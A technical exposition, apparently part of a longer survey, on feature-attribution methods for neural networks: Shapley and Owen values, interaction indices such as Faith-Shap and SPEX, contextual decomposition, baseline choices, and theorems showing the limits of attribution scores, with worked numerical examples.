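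With three players, we also have to separate what all three produce together from what the pairs among them already produce. The Harsanyi dividend of a set, named after the economist John Harsanyi, is the set's worth minus the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it. Written out in terms of worths, it is

$$d(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) uses the mathematical name for the dividends, the Möbius transform. The dividends are also the amounts in the simple games from the proof of Shapley's theorem.

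Suppose a sentiment model gives the following scores to parts of the phrase "not very good", and 0 when all three words are absent:

| Words present | Score | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| good | 2 | 2 |
| very | 0 | 0 |
| not | −1 | −1 |
| very good | 3 | 1 |
| not good | −2 | −3 |
| not very | −1 | 0 |
| not very good | −2 | −1 |

The dividends add up to −2, the score of the whole phrase. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its set:

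$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{d(S)}{|S|}.$$

"Good" therefore gets 2 + 1/2 − 3/2 − 1/3 = 0.67, "very" gets 0.17 and "not" gets −2.83.

The word "good" scores 0.67 because it is worth 2 by itself and its shares of joint effects add up to −1.33. A word that is worth nothing alone would get the same score from its half of a joint effect of 1.33 with one other word. Only "good" would still make a short review positive if we deleted everything else, but the scores don't show this difference. Joint effects can even cancel a word's own effect, so that its score is 0.

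Merging a group's members into one player changes the group's total only through joint effects that involve at least two members and at least one outsider. Suppose a set includes $a$ members of the group and $b$ outsiders, each a separate player. The members together receive $a/(a+b)$ of that set's dividend, while the merged group receives $1/(1+b)$. The two fractions are equal if $a = 1$ or $b = 0$.

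If we score each word in its own game against the rest, every word gets half of each joint effect it takes part in, however many other words take part. Half is the correct share for pairs but too much for larger sets. In the example, the scores are 0.5 for "good", 0 for "very" and −3 for "not". They add up to −2.5 because they include the three-word dividend one and a half times.

### Values for fixed groups

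If we know in advance which inputs belong together, we can make those groups the players, as groupShapley does. Jullum and colleagues prove that each group's value equals the sum of its members' separate values if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. The proof needs independence because groupShapley averages over the values that absent features are likely to take given the features that are present. A language model rarely meets the first condition, since words in one phrase change the effect of words in another.

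When the two calculations disagree, there is a good argument for using the groups as players. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) gives the example of a credit model that computes $\sigma(-10 + x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3)$, where $x_1$ counts payments less than three months late, $x_2$ counts those more than three months late, and $x_3$ is income. For a customer with values 0, 40 and 20, either $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone brings the output close to 1, so each has a Shapley value of about 1/2 and $x_1$ has a value of 0.

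Suppose the lender records the total number of late payments instead of the number of short delays. The customer's values become 40, 40 and 20, and the same model becomes $\sigma(-10 + \text{total} + \text{long} + \text{income})$. Any one of the three features is enough to bring the output close to 1, so each gets about 1/3. The combined contribution of the two late-payment features has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, although the customer and the prediction are the same. If these two features form one player, they get 1/2 whichever way the lender records late payments.

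The same problem arises with tokens. If an output requires two words, each gets 1/2 of the credit. If the tokeniser splits one of them into two pieces that are both necessary, those pieces together get 2/3.

Grouping also makes very large problems manageable. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, in *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, used grouping to explain a model that predicts bowel disease from gene activity. The data covered 22,283 genes, which they sorted into 50 standard gene sets. The fitted model used genes from 23 of these sets, which still left more than eight million coalitions, so they sampled 5,000. But there is no general way to recover the genes' individual values from the values of the sets.

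The Owen value restores some of this detail by dividing each group's value among its members. It averages over only those orders in which the members of a group join one directly after another. If "very good" is a group in the example above, it gets 1 against −3 for "not", and "good" gets 0.75 of that 1:

| Method | good | very | not | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, three players | 0.67 | 0.17 | −2.83 | −2 |
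| Owen value, "very good" grouped | 0.75 | 0.25 | −3 | −2 |
| Each word against the rest | 0.5 | 0 | −3 | −2.5 |

Repeating the step within each group divides a paragraph's score among its sentences, then each sentence's score among its words. The scores add up to the same total at every level, but they still depend on the choice of groups.

Another option is to give up completeness. The Banzhaf value averages what a player adds to each coalition of the others, weighting all coalitions equally. In the product of three inputs, each input gets 1/4 and a merged pair gets 1/2, so merging two players doesn't change their total. But the three separate values add up to only 3/4. Muschalik and colleagues note that, in the family of weighted averages to which both values belong, only the Shapley value is complete and only the Banzhaf value has this merging property.

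### Scores for interactions

We could report joint effects separately instead of dividing them among the inputs. A full list of dividends is too long to be useful, since 20 inputs have more than a million. Interaction indices therefore score only sets up to a chosen size, and they differ in how they treat the joint effects of larger sets.

The Shapley interaction index averages a set's joint effect over the coalitions that might already be present:

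$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-|S|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\,\Delta_S v(T).$$

Here $\Delta_S v(T)$ is the joint effect of $S$ when $T$ is present. For inputs 1 and 2 in the product of three inputs, the joint effect is 0 without input 3 and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 with it. Each case has weight 1/2, so the pair's score is 1/2.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, object that these scores are not complete, which can exaggerate interactions or give them what seems to be the wrong sign. Their index leaves the dividends of sets below the maximum size unchanged and divides each larger set's dividend equally among its subsets of the maximum size. With pairs as the maximum, each of the product's three pairs gets 1/3 of its single dividend of 1.

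Tsai and colleagues reply that this favours the largest sets too heavily. Faith-Shap instead chooses scores whose sums come as close as possible to the worth of every coalition. Let each input in the product score $a$ and each pair score $b$. Completeness requires $3a + 3b = 1$. The scores predict $a$ for a single input and $2a + b$ for a pair, but both are worth 0. With three inputs, both errors have the same weight, so we minimise $a^2 + (2a+b)^2$ and get $a = -1/6$ and $b = 1/2$.

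| Index for the product of three inputs | Each input | Each pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3 | none | 1 |
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

Faith-Shap gives each input a negative score even though no input lowers this output. The negative scores are corrections that improve the overall fit, so reading them as contributions would be misleading. Tsai and colleagues point out that the usual axioms no longer determine a single index when they are extended to interactions. Each index therefore needs a further requirement, which determines what a pair's score means.

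### Finding interactions in long texts

A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs of words and more than 75 million sets of five. Methods that list every interaction can handle only about 20 inputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) can handle about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter.

SPEX masks different combinations of words, runs the model on each, and describes the output as a sum of terms:

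$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T).$$

A term adds its coefficient $F(T)$ when an even number of the words in $T$ are present and subtracts it when the number is odd. With two players, the pair's coefficient is a quarter of their joint effect. SPEX chooses the masks so that each large coefficient produces a distinct pattern of plus and minus signs in the results. It then identifies the words in $T$ from that pattern with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals.

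We can calculate dividends from these coefficients afterwards. Searching for dividends directly works less well because calculating the dividend of five words involves adding and subtracting 32 outputs, which can magnify small errors in them.

In tests on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX predicted the outputs for randomly masked texts up to about 20% better than methods that score single inputs. In "Her acting never fails to impress", the single-input methods gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails", while SPEX found a positive interaction between them. In one question with 128 sentences of source text, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

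Kang and colleagues also examined GPT-4o mini's answers to a puzzle in which a runaway trolley is heading away from five people. The model had to say whether it is true that you should not pull the lever, and it wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle, in which the trolley is heading towards the people. The interaction fits that explanation better than the single-word scores do, but they did not test that explanation further.

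SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions of up to five inputs among 100. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this number about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that important interactions among many inputs usually contain important interactions among fewer inputs. When they removed one input from a set with a large coefficient, the remaining set also had a large coefficient more than 80% of the time. They measured this on 20 examples from each of two tasks, so it may not hold in general.

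ProxySPEX fits a collection of small decision trees to the model's masked outputs and reads the coefficients from the trees. Such trees easily learn nested patterns, in which large interactions contain smaller ones. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep the trees' accuracy. ProxySPEX predicted masked outputs 15% to 25% better than a linear model with one weight per input. Butler and colleagues found that it does worse on artificial functions that lack this nested structure.

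SHAP scores have also been reported to predict masked outputs worse than a constant would. This is partly because the test used random masks, which remove about half of the words, whereas the regression that yields Shapley values gives most weight to coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. But the result also means that the sum of the remaining words' Shapley values is a poor guide to a model's output on a heavily shortened text.

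Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) introduced the newest method, ProxySHAP, in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. It extends tree-based regression adjustment from single inputs to interactions, calculates the trees' interaction indices exactly, and makes the correction for the trees' errors optional. Across 54 datasets, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the best regression method. The correction gets noisier with more inputs and larger interactions, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. For CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, using the correction took about ten times as long and didn't improve the results.

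The shapiq library supplies exact interactions for 2,042 test games, which can be used to check such estimates on small inputs. For a long text, the main check is how well the fitted function predicts the model's outputs when parts of the text are masked, but a function can predict these well overall and still get a particular interaction wrong.

### Growing groups from single words

These methods run the model thousands of times, while CD scores a group in a single pass. It still needs to know which group to score. Singh and colleagues automate that choice with agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which builds larger groups from smaller ones:

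1. Score every word or pixel separately with CD.
2. Add the groups with the highest priority to a tree. At the start, a group's priority is its score.
3. Extend each of these groups by one neighbouring word or pixel, in every possible way.
4. Give each extended group a priority equal to the rise in its CD score, and return to step 2.

For text, the process stops when it has included every word. For images, it stops after a set number of rounds and then merges the remaining patches. The user sees the tree with a score at each branch.

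In one film review, the tree showed that an LSTM scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a longer phrase, about failing to lift the film out of the ordinary, as negative. Both scores were reasonable, but the score for the two phrases together was wrongly positive, so the error came from how the LSTM combined them.

The rise in score includes the new word's own contribution as well as any joint effect. Suppose CD gave the scores in the "not very good" table. Extending "very" to "very good" raises the score by 3, while extending "good" to the same phrase raises it by 1. The joint effect is 1 in both cases, and the other 2 in the first case is what "good" contributes alone. ACD can therefore merge a strong word with its neighbour even when the two do not interact. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) defines the interaction score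 between two groups as their combined score minus the scores of both original groups, which removes the word's own effect.

ACD also considers only neighbouring inputs. It could not have joined the four scattered words in the trolley puzzle without including everything between them.

### The human study

Singh and colleagues tested whether ACD helps people judge a model. Eleven graduate students at their university, all of whom had taken a machine learning class, compared a normal model with a copy with partly scrambled weights. On SST, for example, the scrambling lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%.

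In each comparison, the students saw explanations of both models' predictions on two examples and chose the model they thought was more accurate overall. Each model was right about one of the two examples, so the students could not just pick the one that had answered correctly. With three datasets, four explanation methods and three sets of examples, each student made 36 comparisons.

On SST, the students chose correctly significantly more often with ACD than with integrated gradients or occlusion, which scores a group by removing it. ACD was not significantly better than plain CD scores, so the tree may have contributed little to the gain. On handwritten digits, the methods performed similarly. On ImageNet, only ACD did better than guessing, but its advantage over the other methods was not statistically significant, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.15. There were only 33 answers per method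 on each dataset, all from the same eleven people and the same few examples.

The students also ranked the four methods by how much each explanation made them trust a prediction. ACD ranked clearly highest on SST and ImageNet, where its average rank was 3.5 out of 4.

Trust is a poor measure of whether an explanation is correct. All the predictions in the ranking task were right, so any explanation that made the model look sensible would have done well. A correct explanation should sometimes reduce trust, for example by showing that an image network recognises a puck partly by the skates next to it. The task of choosing the better model had right answers, but they concerned the models' accuracy. Scrambled weights might make a model's scores look noisy, and a student could notice this even if the scores were wrong about which words the model relied on.

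The 2021 chapter by Singh and colleagues uses "descriptive accuracy" to mean how well an explanation captures what a model has learned. They suggest checking this by training a model on simulated data from a known process and seeing whether the explanation recovers that process. The human study did not include such a check.

The original ACD paper also tested the method's stability against adversarial changes to handwritten digits, which are small alterations designed to make a network misclassify an image. The researchers ranked the pixels by when they joined the tree and compared the rankings before and after each change. Across five kinds of attack, the correlations were between 0.59 and 0.76, compared with 0.13 to 0.26 for trees built from occlusion scores.

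Singh and colleagues conclude that ACD captures fundamental features of an image and ignores noise. But the altered pixels changed the network's answer, so a correct explanation should differ somewhere between the two images. A tree that mostly followed the digit's visible shape would also be stable, but it wouldn't show what caused the error.

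## What stands in for a group that is left out?

Shapley values and joint effects both compare outputs with some inputs present and others absent, so they depend on what replaces the absent inputs. There are five main choices:

- Zero inside the unit: contextual decomposition (CD) leaves an absent part out of the sum that goes into an activation function.
- A reference input: absent inputs take their values from one fixed input, such as a black image or a text made of padding tokens.
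- The average activation: CD-T, the version of CD for transformers, counts an attention head as absent when its output equals its average over some set of texts.
- Independent draws: absent inputs take their values from a random example in the data, whatever the present inputs are. This gives marginal, or interventional, Shapley values.
- Conditional draws: absent inputs take values that occur in the data alongside the present ones. This gives conditional, or observational, Shapley values.

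*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* notes that the meaning of a zero baseline can be arbitrary. If a model takes in a temperature, for example, zero is the freezing point of water in Celsius but about −18 °C in Fahrenheit, so changing the units changes the comparison. Sundararajan and Najmi require scores to stay the same under a change of units, so the baseline has to be converted too.

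Independent draws avoid relying on a single reference input by averaging over many, as G-DeepSHAP does.

### An input that the model ignores

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example that shows how much the choice can matter. A model has two inputs and returns the first, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In the data, the inputs are either both 0 or both 1, equally often. We want to explain the output for (1, 1).

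| Replacement for absent inputs | Neither present | Only $x_1$ | Only $x_2$ | Both | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average (0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Independent draws | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional draws | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Only conditional draws give $x_2$ any credit. When $x_2 = 1$ is the only input present, $x_1$ must also be 1 because the two always match in the data, so the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1. If the inputs agreed only 90% of the time, $x_1$ would get 0.3 and $x_2$ would get 0.2. If they were independent, $x_2$ would get 0 under every choice.

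This is consistent with the null-player axiom, which applies to the game rather than the model. Although the model ignores $x_2$, including $x_2$ changes the worth of a coalition in the game.

Words and pixels are strongly correlated with their neighbours, so the problem would be common in networks that process text or images. If a model responded only to "Angeles", "Los" would still get a nonzero conditional score, because "Los" makes "Angeles" likely to follow.

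### True to the model

Janzing and colleagues argue for independent draws on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations among the things those inputs describe. We can set one input without changing the others, so to measure its effect we should draw the others from their usual distribution. Conditional draws mix the input's effect with the information it carries about the others.

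SHAP's definition uses conditional expectations, but Lundberg and Lee approximated them with independent draws. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation correct and the definition mistaken. In their experiments with linear models, the marginal scores, which use independent draws, came much closer than the conditional scores to $\alpha_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, where $\alpha_j$ is the model's weight for input $j$. But a linear model's marginal Shapley values equal this expression by definition, so the experiments show how far the two kinds of score differ but not which is right.

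Sundararajan and Najmi add a practical objection. Suppose no other example in the data shares any value with the input we want to explain. Any one value then identifies the whole input, so whichever feature joins first gets all the credit, and averaging over orders gives every feature the same score. In their model of diabetes progression, a tiny amount of noise in the data would make the scores for body mass index and sex identical. Counting similar examples as matches reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar an example has to be to count.

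They also give an example in which conditional scores are not additive. The example depends on changing the players: each of two functions has a single input as its only player, while their sum has both inputs as players. If both inputs are players throughout, the conditional scores add up, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single reference input. They prove that, once this input is chosen, the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies a list of axioms about the model itself, including a score of 0 for any input that the model ignores. The theorem leaves the choice of reference input open, which they consider partly an advantage. For example, an explanation for a rejected loan applicant could use a reference input with the same age, so that age gets no credit and the scores cover only what the applicant can change.

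### True to the data

The main objection to independent draws is that they combine values that never occur together. According to *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, splicing examples this way would be justified only if all the features were independent. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values, adds that a model's output on such implausible combinations has little practical relevance.

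Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on what the user wants to know. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and, for each applicant, replaced the highest-scoring features with their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked the features by marginal scores. But the test was almost certain to favor those scores, because the model was linear before its final conversion to a probability, so replacing a feature with its average changed the log-odds by exactly its marginal score.

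Their second test measured how well the scores identify the genes that affect an outcome, whether or not the model uses them. They took gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a linear model that tends to choose one gene from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal scores, because the conditional scores also credited genes that the model did not use. Marginal scores did about as well when applied to a model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, whereas calculating the conditional scores took six hours.

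The two sides also draw opposite lessons for fairness. Chen and colleagues found that body mass index received a nonzero conditional score in a mortality model that did not use it. They suggest using such scores to detect models that rely on proxies for a sensitive feature. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that the same scores could lead an auditor to believe that a model uses a feature when it does not. Both are right, because a conditional score does not distinguish between using a feature and using something correlated with it.

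Recent work has not settled whether to use conditional or marginal Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional form as standard, but *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) notes that the popular shap package mainly estimates marginal values. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) favours the conditional form for studying which features carry information about a prediction, rather than the effect of intervening on them. It also provides confidence intervals for conditional importance across a dataset, which existing software lacked.

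Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether the choice matters to users. Thirty-seven people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, each with one of eight kinds of Shapley explanation or none. No kind reliably improved their accuracy, but conditional scores raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%.

A baseline of zero did best of the eight on a standard test of faithfulness, which removes the highest-scoring features and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Yet the reviewers found its explanations the least clear. Neither result can settle which baseline to use, because the removal test itself requires choosing a replacement for the removed features, and clarity is not evidence of accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used only tabular data and caution that results may differ for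 images and language.

A method meant to explain what a network does with a phrase should, it seems, always give a score of 0 to a phrase that the network ignores. Conditional Shapley values can give such a phrase a nonzero score, which counts against them, but rejecting them does not solve the problem of unrealistic inputs.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The simplest way to find out what a phrase contributes alone is to give the network only that phrase. Jin and colleagues call this Direct Feed and show that it can give misleading scores. They trained an LSTM on ordinary film reviews and also on isolated words with their labels reversed, so that "good" as a complete text counted as negative. This LSTM classified reviews as accurately as the original LSTM, but the correlation between its Direct Feed word scores and the coefficients of a linear model was −0.38, compared with 0.68 for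 the original.

The Direct Feed scores correctly describe what this LSTM does with single words. They are misleading only if we take them to describe what the words do in reviews. An ordinary network has not had reversed training on fragments, but it may have had little training on them, so its output on fragments may also be a poor guide to what they do in full inputs.

CD never runs the network on a fragment, but half of its rule for activation functions does something similar inside each unit by setting the remainder to zero. If real texts always contribute a large negative remainder to a ReLU, the phrase may never switch that unit on, yet CD still gives the phrase a share.

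### Zero or average for an attention head

When searching for circuits, Hsu and colleagues also tried a version of CD-T that treated a head's whole output as relevant, instead of only the output's deviation from its average. In this version, an absent head contributed zero.

Suppose one entry of a head's output is 5 on the sentence about Mary, John and the apple, and averages 4.8 over similar sentences with random names. The relevant part of the output is 5 when measured from zero but only 0.2 when measured from the average, because most of the output reflects the form of the sentence rather than the names. The average is therefore better for finding heads that identify the right name, since measuring from zero would also give high scores to heads that respond to any sentence of this kind.

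The set of texts used to compute the average matters for the same reason. For the year-completion task, Hsu and colleagues used impossible sentences in which an event ends before it starts, and for the Python task they used functions with random variable names.

Circuits found with averages generally preserved more of the model's performance for their size on the year and Python tasks, but the two versions were about equal on the name task. Hsu and colleagues say averages did better because they keep a general concept of the task and so disrupt the model less. The test may also have favoured averages, because it replaced the heads outside each circuit with activations from the altered texts.

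An average can be unrealistic too. If a unit's activation is always either −1 or 1, its average may be 0, a value the later layers never receive.

### Sampling the context

A weakness of CD's negation scores is that a phrase's share of an activation depends on the remainder. Jin and colleagues want a phrase's score to stay the same when the words around it change. Singh and colleagues' revised rules achieve this at the activation function, but they still divide the intercept in a way that depends on the remainder.

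In Jin and colleagues' repair, Sampling and Contextual Decomposition (SCD), the relevant part after an activation function $f$ is

$$\beta' = E_\gamma\big[f(\beta + \gamma) - f(\gamma)\big],$$

where the average runs over the remainders $\gamma$ that different contexts produce. Suppose a phrase contributes 1 to a tanh, and the remainder is −2, 0 or 2 in three equally likely contexts:

| Remainder | Change when the phrase is added | CD share | SCD share |
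|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.202 | 0.482 | 0.332 |
| 0 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.332 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.396 | 0.332 |

CD averages the change in the actual context with 0.762, the change when the remainder is zero. SCD averages the three changes, so it gives the phrase the same share in every context. This share is lower than any of CD's because the zero remainder, where tanh is steepest, has a weight of one third instead of one half.

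Jin and colleagues train a language model on the classifier's training texts to obtain realistic contexts. For each phrase, they use the model to generate 20 replacements for the ten words next to it. They then run the classifier on the resulting texts and record the input to every activation function. For each function, they calculate the average change in output when the phrase's part is removed from the input. Words further from the phrase are not replaced, so the score is independent only of the nearby context.

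SCD abandons the Shapley rule by using only the half of the two-player formula in which the phrase joins last. For products, it likewise gives the phrase $\beta_1\beta_2$ plus the full cross-terms $\beta_1\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_1\beta_2$, averaged over contexts, whereas CD's original rule gives it neither cross-term.

Sampling and Occlusion (SOC) applies the idea to the whole model. It runs the model twice for each sampled context, once with the phrase and once with padding tokens in its place, then averages the differences in output across contexts. With 20 contexts, SOC takes 40 runs per phrase, but it works for any model and needs no rules for dividing activations.

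SOC also gives a score of 0 to any phrase that the model ignores, which conditional Shapley values may not do. The sampled words depend on the phrase, but the same words appear in both runs. In the example where $f = x_1$, input $x_2$ scores 0 even though its value determines which $x_1$ we draw. The padding is still an unrealistic replacement for the phrase. Jin and colleagues also tried sampling a replacement phrase but found no improvement.

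### Results on BERT and LSTMs

Jin and colleagues tested these methods on LSTMs and on BERT, a transformer that reads a whole text at once. They used SST-2, the two-class version of the film-review data, and TACRED, in which a model names the relation between two people or organisations in a sentence. GradSHAP combines integrated gradients with SHAP. "ACD" here stands for the revised rules of Singh and colleagues. The table shows how each method's scores correlate with a linear model's coefficients for words and with human sentiment labels for phrases.

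| Method | BERT, SST-2 words | BERT, SST-2 phrases | LSTM, SST-2 phrases | BERT, TACRED words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| ACD | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Direct Feed | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| GradSHAP | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| SCD | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| SOC | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

SCD and SOC improve greatly on CD for BERT but much less for the LSTM, where feeding in the phrase alone does almost as well. For BERT on SST-2 phrases, SCD only matches GradSHAP.

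Context dependence does not seem to be the main reason for CD's poor results on BERT. Leave-one-out depends entirely on the context, yet it reaches a correlation of 0.76 on TACRED, where CD's scores are almost unrelated to the coefficients. Jin and colleagues also averaged each word's scores over the 2,210 SST-2 test texts, which should remove much of the variation between contexts, but CD's word correlation for BERT rose only from 0.23 to 0.36, while SCD's was 0.56.

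The half of CD's rule that sets the remainder to zero is a more likely cause. Leave-one-out and SCD never do this, and its effects could build up over BERT's 12 layers. This explanation also fits the finding that SCD and SOC did much worse when Jin and colleagues filled the surrounding positions with padding instead of sampled words. Realistic contexts may therefore matter more than their number, although the correlations also rose with the number of samples.

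The standards of comparison do not depend on context, as in Murdoch and colleagues' tests. A method that averages over contexts should therefore match them better, even if it is no more accurate about how BERT treats a particular review.

### One prediction or many

Whether context independence is a good aim depends on the question being asked about the model. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the score a global explanation, which describes a model's average behaviour over many texts. This is useful for finding general patterns. On TACRED, for example, they used SCD to find that an LSTM treated "a sister" followed by a person's name as evidence that two people were siblings.

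To explain why a model misjudged one review, we need to know a phrase's effect in that review. If "favorite" appears in "used to be my favorite", sampled contexts will mostly show its usual positive effect. Jin and colleagues instead score longer and longer phrases, so that the scores for "my favorite" and "used to be my favorite" show where the meaning changes. This works when the words that matter are close together. If a remark several sentences earlier reverses the meaning, only a very long phrase will include both, and that phrase's score will also include the effect of everything in between.

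## When do the scores fail to explain what a model does?

Consider a network with two inputs and a hidden layer of two ReLU units:

$$f(a,b) = \text{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a+b-1).$$

For inputs of 0 or 1, this network computes exclusive-or, so its output is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. Let $a = b = 1$, with a baseline of zero. Adding $a$ first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it after $b$ lowers the output from 1 to 0. These changes average to 0, so $a$ has a Shapley value of 0, and so does $b$. Yet removing either input alone would change the output from 0 to 1.

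The calculation is correct. The Shapley value divides the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. Here that difference is 0, and two interchangeable inputs must get equal shares of it. We cannot determine from the score whether the output depends on $a$, or what the output would be without $a$.

Contextual decomposition (CD) gives the same answer. With the Shapley rule and the intercept first, $a$ has a share of 1 in the first unit and 0.5 in the second, so its score is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. The revised rules of Singh and colleagues also give 0, because they assign half of the second unit's intercept to $a$, and ReLU(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The shares in the hidden units show that $a$ affected both, but a user who reads only the final score will miss this.

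*CAFE* (Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with a network that outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal. For the input (1, 1), five standard methods, including integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule, give both inputs a score of 0. The two inputs cancel inside each hidden unit, so neither unit switches on, and the output of 1 comes from an intercept. The CAFE method tracks positive and negative effects separately through the network. At its highest sensitivity to conflicts between them, it assigns each input a positive effect of 1 and a negative effect of 1, and assigns 1 to the intercept.

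### Measuring what the average hides

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) shows how this cancellation could hide discrimination. Suppose a university admits an applicant if $g + d - 2gd$ is positive, where $g$ is −1 for men and 1 for women, and $d$ is −1 or 1 for its two departments. In department 1, a man gets 2 and is admitted, while a woman gets 0 and is rejected. If both variables average 0 and are independent, the four coalitions for that woman are worth 0, 1, 1 and 0, as in the exclusive-or example, so her gender gets a score of 0 even though it decided the outcome.

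Kumar and colleagues' remedy is to report a residual next to each Shapley value. The residual is 0 if the input adds the same amount to every coalition. To calculate it, they list every step that adds one player to a coalition. They enter the input's contribution for each step that adds the input, and 0 for every other step. They then find the game whose steps are closest to this list in squared error. In that game, the worth of all the players together is the input's Shapley value. The residual is the difference between the list and the game's steps.

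For two groups, the length of the residual is half the size of their joint effect. In the exclusive-or example, the joint effect is −2, so the residual has length 1. This nonzero residual shows that the score of 0 does not mean "no effect".

Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in a decision tree that predicts whether an office is occupied. In one case, taking the light level into account raises the predicted probability from 0.24 to 0.40 if the hour is unknown, but lowers it from 0.25 to 0.01 if the hour is known. The average of these two changes is −0.04, which makes the light level look unimportant.

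Computing exact residuals requires the worth of every coalition, so it is feasible only for up to about 20 to 30 players. A phrase and its context are two players, so four runs of the network are enough. Kumar and colleagues caution that people may find residuals as hard to interpret as Shapley values, and they did not test whether residuals improve people's decisions.

### What the axioms do not justify

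The Shapley axioms determine a unique way to divide an output, but they don't establish what the shares can be used for. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) illustrates this with a model that multiplies its inputs. If the inputs are independent and have mean 0, every coalition has value 0 except the one containing all the inputs, so the inputs get equal shares. With two inputs, 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input's share is 0.5. But raising the first input by 1 increases the output to 1.1, while raising the second by 1 increases it to 11.

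Kumar and colleagues criticize the additivity axiom. Without it, we could divide the output equally among all non-null players. This would explain a linear model poorly, since it would ignore the weights. The Shapley value does reflect the weights of a linear model, but it divides the output equally when the model is the product of the inputs. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the Shapley value is as uninformative about the effects of changing inputs in non-additive models as an equal division would be in linear ones.

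Giving two multiplied inputs equal shares is reasonable if we only want to divide the credit, since neither produces anything without the other, but it is misleading if we want to know which input to change. Young's theorem is a weaker defence of the Shapley value. It derives the value without additivity, so the value doesn't depend on an axiom chosen only for convenience. But Young's conditions lead to the same equal shares, so the theorem doesn't show that the value is helpful.

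A positive score doesn't always mean that increasing the input increases the output, even when there is only one input. Kumar and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. At $x = 1$ the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the score is 2. But the output is at its maximum there, so any change to $x$ will lower it.

Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP scores represent but still relied on them to judge whether a model was ready for use.

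### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the last problem is general. The three small networks below illustrate the argument. Each has one input, which we set to 1, and a baseline of 0.

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Near 1, the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU($x$) | 0 | 1 | rises |
| 2 ReLU($x$) − 2 ReLU($x$ − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | stays constant |
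| 3 ReLU($x$) − 4 ReLU($x$ − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | falls |

With only one input, completeness requires its score to equal the actual output minus the baseline output, which is 1 for all three networks. We therefore cannot tell from the score whether a small increase in the input would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

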